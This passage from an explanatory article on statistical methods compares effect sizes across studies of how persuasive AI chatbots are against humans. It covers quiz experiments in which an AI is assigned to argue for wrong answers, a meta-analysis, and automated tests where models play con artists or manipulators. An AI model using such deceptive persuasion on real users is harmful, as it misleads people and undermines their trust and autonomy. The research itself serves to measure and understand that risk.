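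These correlations come from few data points, so they don't rule out a moderate correlation between the two effects. The approximate 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the 15 conditions and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the eight strategies. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any link harder to detect. And because the correlations compare conditions, not individuals, someone whose support rises may still become more likely to sign. But until researchers find a stable link, nobody can calculate an effect on signing from an effect on support.

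The size of an effect on one behaviour doesn't predict the size of the effect on another either. In the first experiment, the persuasive conversation made people 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the organization behind the petition instead of switching it to another charity, but it raised the average gift from their own bonus by only 8 pence.

### Choosing the answer a persuader argues for

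*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion with a quiz. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions. Some were trivia, some paired the correct answer with an invented one, and some asked for a forecast, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Quiz takers chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans won £10 bonuses.

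The researchers measured the compliance rate, which is the share of a quiz taker's answers that match the side the persuader argued for. It averaged 67.5 percent with the AI and 59.9 percent with human persuaders, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

A compliance rate of 67.5 percent doesn't mean that the AI changed two thirds of the answers. The researchers didn't ask each question before the conversation, so the rate includes answers that people would have chosen anyway. Suppose a quiz taker working alone gets a share $q$ of the questions right. Without any persuasion, her answers match the assigned side in $q$ of the cases where that side is correct and in $1-q$ of the cases where it is incorrect. With equal numbers of both, her compliance rate is

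$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = 50\%$$

whatever her knowledge. On this reckoning, the AI raised compliance by about 17.5 percentage points and the human persuaders raised it by about 10. In terms of the persuasion rate, and if nobody reacted against the arguments, the AI won over about 35 percent of the answers that would otherwise have gone the other way, and humans about 20 percent.

These results measure which quiz answers people chose, not how far their attitudes shifted. A quiz taker who is 51 percent sure picks the same option as one who is certain, while on an agreement scale they might answer 51 and 100. Quiz takers also win money for being right, and they probably have no opinion to defend on a question about an invented civilization. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that changing one's mind about such questions was unlikely to have serious social consequences, and that it is unclear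 whether the results extend to more complex persuasion in the real world.

The AI's lead also depends on how the researchers score the forecasts. For compliance, they treated the continuation of a two-week trend as the correct answer, because nobody yet knew the outcome. Four of the 18 trends didn't continue. For accuracy, they scored the forecasts by what actually happened. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2 percent right. When persuaders argued for the correct answer, accuracy was 82.4 percent with the AI and 78.0 percent with humans. When they argued for the incorrect one, it was 55.1 percent with the AI and 62.4 percent with humans. The same answers therefore give the AI an average lead of 5.9 percentage points in accuracy and 7.6 in compliance.

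### Starting position and timing

The quiz study also shows that an effect has less room to grow when the outcome is already near its limit. The AI's lead over human persuaders in compliance was only 3.5 percentage points when they argued for correct answers, but 10.3 when they argued for incorrect ones. Human persuaders achieved 85 percent compliance with correct answers, so the AI could not have beaten them by more than 15 points. As a check, the researchers removed 12 questions that more than 90 percent of people answered correctly on their own. Without these, the AI's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 15.3 points instead of 12.2, and its deceptive arguments lowered it by 10.9 instead of 15.1. Whether the AI appears better at informing people or at misleading them therefore depends on which questions are included.

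The effect an attitude study measures can depend on how much its participants already agreed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 scale points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 among those at the 75th. The researchers suggest that people who already agreed may have had less room to move. If one team recruits sceptics and another recruits sympathizers, their results could differ by a factor of two, even with the same AI and human opponents.

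A sympathetic audience can make the effect on actions larger. In the petition experiments, the increase in support came mostly from people who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who did. The researchers checked whether supporters were already too near the top of the attitude scale to rise much, and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern. A study with many prior supporters could therefore report a small effect on attitudes and a large one on signing.

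The size of an effect can depend on when it is measured, even within one session. In the quiz, the AI led human persuaders by about 13 percentage points on the first question, and its lead shrank by about 1 point with each further question. A three-question quiz would probably have given an average lead of about 12 points. Over longer periods the change can be larger. Among people who answered a follow-up survey for the expert-persuader study, the AI's lead over humans fell from 5.6 scale points to 1.5 points after five to ten months.

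### Two leads of about 8 points

The 8.2-point lead over ordinary participants in the expert-persuader study and the 7.6-point lead in the quiz study look like a replication. Both teams compared AI with crowd workers who could earn a bonus, and the later team modelled its bonus on the quiz study's. Both write "percentage points". The intervals around the two leads overlap almost completely, at 6.7 to 9.7 and 4.7 to 10.6. A comparison line by line gives a different picture:

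| | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Schoenegger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the AI | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Unit | Scale points | Percentage points |
| Contrast | AI against ordinary participants with a bonus | AI against ordinary participants with a bonus |
| Outcome | Agreement with a British policy proposal, on three 0–100 items | Choice of one of two quiz answers |
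| Baseline | Each person's own earlier answer, plus a neutral-chat group | No earlier answer; about 50% compliance expected without persuasion |
| Delay | None, with a follow-up months later | None, and no follow-up |
| Conversation | One issue, about 14 minutes | Ten questions, two to three minutes each |
| AI | Several leading models of 2025 and 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, version of October 2024 |

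The contrast matches, and so does the delay of the main measurement. The unit, outcome and baseline don't.

Standardizing doesn't make the two results comparable. With the running example's standard deviation of 28, the 8.2 scale points are a *d* of 0.29. Schoenegger and colleagues report standard deviations of about 20 percentage points, which would make their result 0.38. But those are standard deviations of each person's average over ten questions. Single answers, which either match the persuader's side or don't, have a standard deviation of about 48 points, and dividing by that gives 0.16. The quiz effect is therefore larger or smaller than the attitude effect depending on which standard deviation the analyst uses, and neither quiz figure measures attitude change.

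Ratios remove the difference in units but not the other differences between the studies. The AI's effect was about 1.8 times that of ordinary participants in the quiz study, if 50 percent is the baseline, and about 2.7 times in the later expert-persuader study. Newer models could explain the increase, but so could longer conversations or the change from facts to policies. Quiz takers may also have become warier of the AI, since 91 percent of those who talked with it recognized that it was an AI. Isolating the effect of newer models would require running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the later study's design.

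In both studies, an AI persuaded people more than ordinary participants offered a bonus did, at least immediately. Because the tasks were so different, this agreement is stronger evidence that the AI's lead is real than the same result from two identical quizzes would have been. But it is a coincidence that 8.2 and 7.6 are so close.

### When a rough comparison is enough

A rough comparison across studies can be defended as better than none, since nobody will ever test every persuader in one experiment. The paper on the petition experiments reviews earlier randomized experiments on petition signing and finds that the AI's effects were similar to many of the published ones and often larger, including some from face-to-face canvassing. The paper acknowledges that these studies vary considerably, but they all measure the same action, so the review can show that the AI's effects are within or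 above the range of familiar methods. It can't rank the AI against canvassers, because they approached different people about different petitions and didn't pay them to listen.

A large gap is convincing only if the remaining differences between the studies couldn't have produced it. In the expert-persuader study, comparing the AI with elite debaters instead of a neutral chat cut its result by almost a factor of three, from 12.9 points to 4.6. Its effect relative to the neutral chat also shrank by almost a factor of seven over several months. If one study reports an AI's immediate effect relative to a neutral chat and another reports an AI's lead over skilled humans, a threefold difference between the results is no reason to think that either AI is more persuasive.

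The 1.41-point difference in the paragraph experiment by Röttger and colleagues can be roughly compared with the AI's 8.2-point lead over ordinary participants. Both figures are in scale points and compare AI with ordinary people, and both studies measured British adults' political opinions immediately, using three items. The 12.9-point figure is less comparable because it measures AI conversations against a neutral chat, while the 1.41 measures AI-assisted paragraphs against human writing. Dividing 12.9 by 1.41 would therefore give the misleading result that AI conversations are nine times as persuasive as AI-assisted paragraphs.

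The 1.41 is also an average over an unusual selection of paragraph pairs. The researchers chose half of the pairs because AI help had changed readers' impressions of the writer a great deal, and half because it had changed them very little. The AI's lead was 2.87 points in the first half and not significant in the second. Even 2.87 is less than half of 6.7, the lower limit for the conversations, so AI probably had a larger lead over ordinary people in the conversations than in the paragraphs. It is unclear why, because the writers were stating their own opinions, while the AI in the conversations was instructed to persuade, had several turns to do it and, in many cases, was a newer model.

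## Pooling and ranking results across studies

Twenty studies are too many to compare line by line, so researchers usually average the effects in a meta-analysis, or ignore the effect sizes and compare only how the persuaders rank. Neither method removes the differences in contrast, outcome and timing between studies, but both can show how much the results vary.

### How random-effects pooling works

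Suppose that study $i$ finds a standardized difference $g_i$ with a standard error of $s_i$. The simplest average weights each study by $1/s_i^2$, so that precise studies count for more. This assumes that all the studies estimate one true effect and differ only by chance, which is hard to believe if one of them is about trivia questions and another about vaccination. A random-effects model assumes instead that each study has its own true effect, and that these true effects scatter around a mean $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The estimate of the mean is

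$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum w_i g_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

If the results vary more than their standard errors can explain, the model treats the excess variation as real differences between the studies and uses it to estimate $\tau$.

Suppose a small experiment estimates that an AI leads human persuaders by 0.30, with a standard error of 0.12, and a large one estimates no lead, with a standard error of 0.03. If both estimate the same true effect, their weighted average is 0.02. If true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation ($\tau$) of 0.10, the average is 0.09. The random-effects model gives the large experiment a smaller share of the weight because its estimate is precise only for its own setting.

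Meta-analysts usually also report $I^2$, the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between studies and not from sampling noise:

$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $s$ is a typical standard error. $I^2$ is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are. If their standard deviation $\tau$ is 2 scale points, $I^2$ is 50 percent when the typical standard error is 2 points and 80 percent when larger samples reduce it to 1. $\tau$ is easier to interpret because it has the same unit as the effect.

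### The 2025 meta-analysis of AI against humans

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven papers with 17,422 participants. The average effect was a Hedges' *g* of 0.02 in favour of the AI, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. $I^2$ was 76%.

The published interval, sample sizes and $I^2$ together imply a $\tau$ of about 0.10, so the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and 0.25. With the running example's standard deviation of 28, that range extends from a human lead of 6 scale points to an AI lead of 7. The pooled 0.02 is therefore a poor forecast of the effect for any particular persuader, audience and task.

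Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases for papers published after December 2022. Their search terms, printed in their preprint, required a word such as "persuasion" or "persuasive" in the title. After removing duplicates they had 112 records, and they read 49 papers in full. They excluded 38 of these for their design, for instance because some lacked a valid comparison between AI and human messages. They then excluded four of the remaining 11, more than a third, because the papers didn't report enough statistics and emailing the researchers didn't get them the missing data.

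Hölbling and colleagues deliberately limited their analysis to direct comparisons with humans, so that differences in software or framing would not be mistaken for differences in persuasiveness. They accepted that few studies would qualify. They included preprints because the field moves quickly, and they chose a random-effects model because they expected effects to vary between settings. One test for publication bias found signs that smaller studies reported systematically different effects (p = 0.018), while another method found no sign of missing studies. With 12 estimates, neither check is very informative.

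### What went into each *g*

None of the seven papers reported a standardized effect, so the team calculated each *g* from means, standard deviations and sample sizes, or from *t*- and *F*-values. Converting *t*- and *F*-values can put the wrong standard deviation in the denominator of *g*. The team's data and code are public, so others can check the calculations.

The 12 estimates cover six kinds of outcome:

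| Outcome | Estimates | What the studies compared |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a political attitude | 4 | Claude with campaign videos, and GPT-4 with human debaters |
| Support for a policy | 3 | Texts by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with human texts |
| Rated effectiveness of a message | 2 | Vaccination messages by GPT-3 with human ones |
| Agreement with a propaganda claim | 1 | Articles by GPT-3 with human propaganda |
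| Intention to act | 1 | Health stories by GPT-4 with human ones |
| Compliance in a quiz | 1 | Claude with other participants |

When a paper had several outcomes, the team chose the one closest to an actual change in belief or behaviour. They used ratings of a message's effectiveness only if a paper had nothing better, because such ratings may overstate persuasion. This rule is sensible, but two of the 12 estimates still rely on how convincing readers found a text, which is a proxy for persuasion, because the original researchers didn't measure a closer outcome.

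The human side of the comparison varies just as much. In the two estimates comparing Claude with campaign videos, the AI held a conversation while the human spoke to a camera, so the medium differs as well as the persuader. Five of the seven papers contributed two estimates each. The analysis treats all 12 estimates as independent, but two comparisons by the same team with similar questions are probably more alike than comparisons by different teams. If so, the interval is somewhat too narrow.

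### Six coefficients for seven papers

Hölbling and colleagues also looked for reasons the results differed. They found no detectable influence of model family, format (a single message or a conversation) or topic when they tested each factor separately. An equation combining all three accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies and reduced $I^2$ to 36 percent.

That equation has six coefficients, and the 12 estimates come from only seven papers. Each paper has its own combination of model family, format and topic, which is the same for all of its estimates. Six coefficients can reproduce almost any pattern of differences among seven combinations, so a good fit was close to guaranteed.

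The coefficients are also unstable, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that the joint equation may overfit. Single messages were 0.05 behind conversations when the team tested format alone and 0.49 behind in the joint equation. GPT-3 models went from slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 to 0.22 more persuasive in the joint equation. All the estimates for Claude come from conversations and all those for GPT-3 from single messages, so it is hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the model. The equation predicts a *g* of 0.44 for GPT-4 conversations about health, a combination that none of the papers tested. For the quiz study it predicts −0.07, a slight human lead, although Schoenegger and colleagues found the AI clearly ahead. The equation may just fit that study badly, but the mismatch is a reason to check the individual estimates before relying on any average of them.

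### A *g* of zero and a persuasive AI

Each *g* in this meta-analysis is the AI's result minus the human's, so a value near zero doesn't mean the AI failed to persuade. With a standard deviation of 28, for example, the chatbot and the teacher's video that argued for in-state tuition each had an effect of a little over 0.3 compared with an unrelated video, but they differed by only 0.01.

Hölbling and colleagues found "insufficient evidence" for an overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, but their meta-analysis does not prove that the two are equally persuasive. Its interval includes an average AI lead of up to 2.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 28 points.

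The search ended on 22 May 2025, and the models in the seven papers range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers who tested later models have found larger leads. In the expert-persuader study, the AI led the groups of humans by 4.6 to 8.2 scale points, or roughly 0.16 to 0.29 standard deviations, well above the pooled interval. Chen and colleagues found in August 2025 that four newer models raised support for in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human video. An updated meta-analysis would therefore probably find a higher average. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies to the average year by year, it slightly favoured humans at first and then rose to about zero. They caution that better models may not be the reason, because the later studies also used more conversations and personalization.

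### Nine rankings of the same fifteen models

Averaging results requires a common unit, which automated tests of persuasion don't have. In these tests, a second language model usually plays the person to be persuaded or judges the text. One test measures how many dollars a model posing as a con artist can extract from a simulated victim. Another measures how far a simulated meat-eater's intentions change on a scale from −6 to +6. A third counts how often a judge prefers the model's text to a reference text.

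Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, therefore compared rankings. They adapted nine published tests to a common setup, with the same simulated listener and the same judge wherever a test needed one, and ran them all on the same fifteen models. For each pair of tests they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

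where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings and $n$ is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, opposite ones −1, and unrelated ones about 0.

The average correlation between tests was 0.25 across the eight that gave stable results, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50. Two tests with a correlation of 0.25 put a random pair of models in the same order roughly 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Seven different models came first in at least one of the nine tests. The agreement came mostly from weak models, which nearly all the tests ranked near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was 0.00.

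Random noise explains little of this. When the team split each test's items in half at random, the two halves produced similar rankings of the models, with reliabilities of 0.82 to 0.99 for the eight stable tests. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29.

Dementaviciute and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to refusals, which they scored as zero. A model that declines to deceive therefore ranks below one that tries and does badly. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused every round of a game in which it had to trick someone into saying a secret word. Excluding refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Some models also refuse indirectly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on a test that asks for a paragraph in support of a false claim, mostly because it corrected the claim instead in 64 percent of its paragraphs. When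 it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with a median of 63 percent for all the models.

The kind of task probably matters too. Rankings from five tests of ordinary argument agreed fairly well (0.56), while those from three tests of manipulation agreed neither with one another (0.03) nor with the other five (0.06). The team tried 18 ways of grouping the tests, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of attempts, so they call this pattern indicative. Some of the agreement also reflects general ability. One test's ranking correlated at 0.90 with the models' scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge and instruction-following. When the team removed the effect of that ability from all the rankings, the average agreement fell to 0.15.

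### What carries over to experiments on people

Many automated tests take their tasks and outcome measures from experiments on people, and Dementaviciute and colleagues suggest that their findings may also be relevant to those experiments. The 0.25 figure itself doesn't carry over, because a language model acting as the listener may respond to different things than a person does. The team could compare its judge with human verdicts for only one of the nine tests, where the two agreed 77 percent of the time.

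Researchers running experiments with human participants also have to distinguish a chatbot's ability to persuade from its willingness, because they will measure little persuasion if the chatbot quietly declines to argue. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found that the chatbots agreed to argue as instructed in every conversation, so their ranking of the chatbots should mostly reflect ability.

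Even so, the models' ranking depended on the instructions. GPT-4.1 came second of four, with an effect of 17.1 percentage points, when the prompt simply asked the models to persuade. It came last, with 12.7 points, when the prompt told them to use information, although the other three models did slightly better than they had with the simple request. A table with only one of these prompts would have been misleading about GPT-4.1.

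Rankings also omit the size of the gaps. On in-state tuition, the first and last models in the same experiment had effects of 22.4 and 18.8 percentage points, each with a standard error of more than 1 point. The gap between these two models was smaller than the last model's lead over the human video, which the order alone would not show.

### One questionnaire for many messages

The most direct way to make results comparable is to test many messages with the same questions, sample source and control condition. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context, Message*, did this during the 2016 American presidential campaign, repeating one experiment week after week for a total of 59 experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people. The effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, in the primaries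 and the general election, and in contested states. They therefore found little sign of the usual explanation for small average effects, which is that advertisements work well on some people or in some circumstances and badly in others.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed a much larger collection of 146 experiments, with 617 video advertisements and about 500,000 respondents. The data came from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for campaigns. All the videos supported Democratic candidates or attacked Republican ones. In every experiment, a control group watched an unrelated public service video, for instance about texting while driving. The archive contains every test of this kind that Swayable ran in the 2018 and 2020 campaigns, so publication bias can't have distorted the averages.

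Respondents answered on 0–10 scales, which the researchers converted to 0–100. They used a random-effects model to estimate both the mean effect and $\tau$, the standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects:

| Elections | Outcome | Mean effect in scale points | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Vote choice | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| 2020, below the presidency | Vote choice | 1.18 | 0.47 |
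| 2020, presidential | Vote choice | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 2018 | Opinion of the candidate | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| 2020, below the presidency | Opinion of the candidate | 1.42 | 0.85 |
| 2020, presidential | Opinion of the candidate | 0.96 | 0.44 |

With the method held constant, the advertisements' effects differed very little in absolute terms. If the true effects follow a normal curve, 95 percent of the presidential advertisements moved vote choice by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The relative differences were larger, with an advertisement one standard deviation above the mean about 50 percent more effective than average. This difference matters to a campaign that will show an advertisement to millions of people, although Hewitt and colleagues assume far smaller effects outside a survey and divide their results by about 100 to simulate real campaigns.

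They calculate that even the largest spread in vote choice equals only 0.03 standard deviations. The $\tau$ of about 0.10 in the AI meta-analysis is more than three times that. Short videos made for the same purpose should vary less in their effects than AI's lead over humans varies across quizzes, debates and vaccination messages. The mixture of methods probably explains some of the larger spread, but nobody can tell from the pooled data how much.

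The archive also shows how hard it is to explain why some messages work better than others. Hewitt and colleagues tested features such as tone, emotion, the messenger and the use of facts. Only one of 39 tests found that a feature predicted an outcome consistently across elections. In that test, "pushier" advertisements improved opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 elections. Even with hundreds of advertisements and nearly identical methods, all the main features together explained at most 39 percent of the variation in effects on vote choice. It would be surprising if three features really explained 82 percent of the variation among 12 very different AI comparisons.

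*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports an AI experiment with a similar design. In spring 2024, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on one of ten policy issues. Some first read a short message by one of 24 language models or by human researchers, and others read nothing. Everyone answered the same four items, so differences between the models can't come from the questionnaire. Larger models were more persuasive, but most of their advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for basic competence, such as staying on topic.

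Context still affects results when studies share a questionnaire. The average advertisement in 2018 moved vote choice nearly three times as far as the average presidential advertisement in 2020. Voters may have known less about the candidates in 2018. The questionnaire also differed slightly, because some 2018 questions offered a "no opinion" answer, which people who had watched the unrelated video chose more often. The analysis excludes people who gave that answer, which may have shifted the 2018 averages.

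### A reference condition that every study shares

The "no opinion" problem also shows why a shared comparison is useful, since subtracting one estimate from another removes any error they share. Dropping the "no opinion" answers changed the estimate for every advertisement in an experiment by about the same amount, so the differences between the advertisements barely changed.

The same principle works across studies if they have a condition in common. A control group alone is a weak link, because it shows where opinion stood without a message but not how easily the participants could be moved. A standard message in each study provides that information. Suppose two teams each test their own AI and also show some participants the same 200-word text:

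| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the AI compared with the control group | 10 points | 6 points |
| Effect of the standard text compared with the control group | 6 points | 3 points |
| The AI's lead over the text | 4 points | 3 points |
| The AI's effect as a multiple of the text's | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The first AI is much more persuasive when each AI is compared only with its control group. But the standard text also had twice the effect in the first study, so those participants or issues were easier to move. Subtracting the text's effect leaves the first AI only 1 point ahead, while dividing by it puts the second AI ahead. To choose between these adjustments, analysts have to decide whether a difficult setting reduces every message's effect by a fixed number of points or by a fixed proportion. They could test which assumption fits better by using several standard messages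 of different strengths.

An earlier AI model can also serve as the standard, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the Levers study tested in all three of its experiments.

Researchers who lack a shared condition sometimes borrow a benchmark from an earlier study. Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with political advertisements from other researchers' experiments. Chen and colleagues object that such effects may not transfer because the participants and settings differ, and their own minimum-wage experiment supports the objection. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so they used the result from their previous study, in which Prolific participants watched a campaign advertisement and shifted by 9.7 percentage points. The two samples looked much alike, but when they reweighted the earlier one to match the new one on ten characteristics, the estimate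 fell to 5.9 points. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, so their lead over the advertisement nearly doubles, from 3.9 points with the original benchmark to 7.7 with the reweighted one. Reweighting also can't correct for characteristics that the researchers didn't measure.

### Reanalysing individual answers

Reweighting requires each person's answers, not just the averages. With individual data, an analyst can exclude inattentive participants by the same rule, adjust for the same variables and calculate effect size the same way in every study. Hewitt and colleagues did this for the whole Swayable archive instead of averaging the results the company had reported.

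As a check, Hewitt and colleagues also recoded vote choice as 0 for answers below the midpoint, 0.5 for answers at the midpoint and 1 for answers above it. For the 2020 elections below the presidency, the average effect was 1.5 percentage points on this measure, compared with 1.2 scale points on the full scale. This ratio comes from data and is close to the running example's 14 to 10, which was based on an assumed normal curve.

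Others can also use public data to find mistakes. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* lists six corrections, none of which changes a conclusion. Several came from recalculating the results with the article's public data. One reduces the spread of true effects on vote choice in 2018 from the 1.5 points given in the article's text to the 1.4 points its table implies.

Reanalysis can't make two teams' questions the same. It also depends on researchers sharing their files, and even basic statistics can be hard to obtain, as with the four papers left out of the AI meta-analysis.

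### What a paper has to publish

Most conversions fail for lack of a few numbers that the original researchers had on their computers. The following would be enough for nearly all the calculations in the previous sections:

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The wording of each item, its end labels, range and direction of scoring | Convert shifts to a 0–100 range and judge whether two studies asked similar questions |
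| What the comparison group did, and when people answered | Identify the contrast and the delay |
| Each condition's size, mean and raw standard deviation, before and after the message | Calculate scale points and *d* with the denominator of their choice |
| The correlation between before- and after-answers in each condition | Convert one version of *d* into another and give the study its proper weight |
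| The estimated effect with its standard error, and a list of the variables in the adjustment | Pool the result without mistaking an adjusted *t*-value for a raw one |
| The number of people who gave each answer, by condition | Calculate shares above any cut, odds ratios, persuasion rates and win rates between recipients |
| For a win rate, the unit compared, the number of conversations behind each result, and the wins, losses and ties | Apply their own rule for ties and compare like with like |
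| The number of people who dropped out, by condition | Judge whether the groups remained comparable |
| The exact model, its instructions and the number of refusals | Separate a model's ability to persuade from its willingness |

For the last of these reasons, Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, including indirect refusals in which a model changes the subject or corrects the claim.

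For a five-point item, much of this fits into one table per condition, counting the people who gave each combination of first and final answer. From those 25 counts, a reader can calculate the means, standard deviations, correlation between first and final answers, share above any cutoff, and share of initial opponents who became supporters. With the tables for two conditions, a reader can also compare each participant in one with each participant in the other and count the wins, losses and ties. On a 0–100 scale, the same table would have more than 10,000 cells, so a file listing each participant's condition and answers, without names, is more practical.
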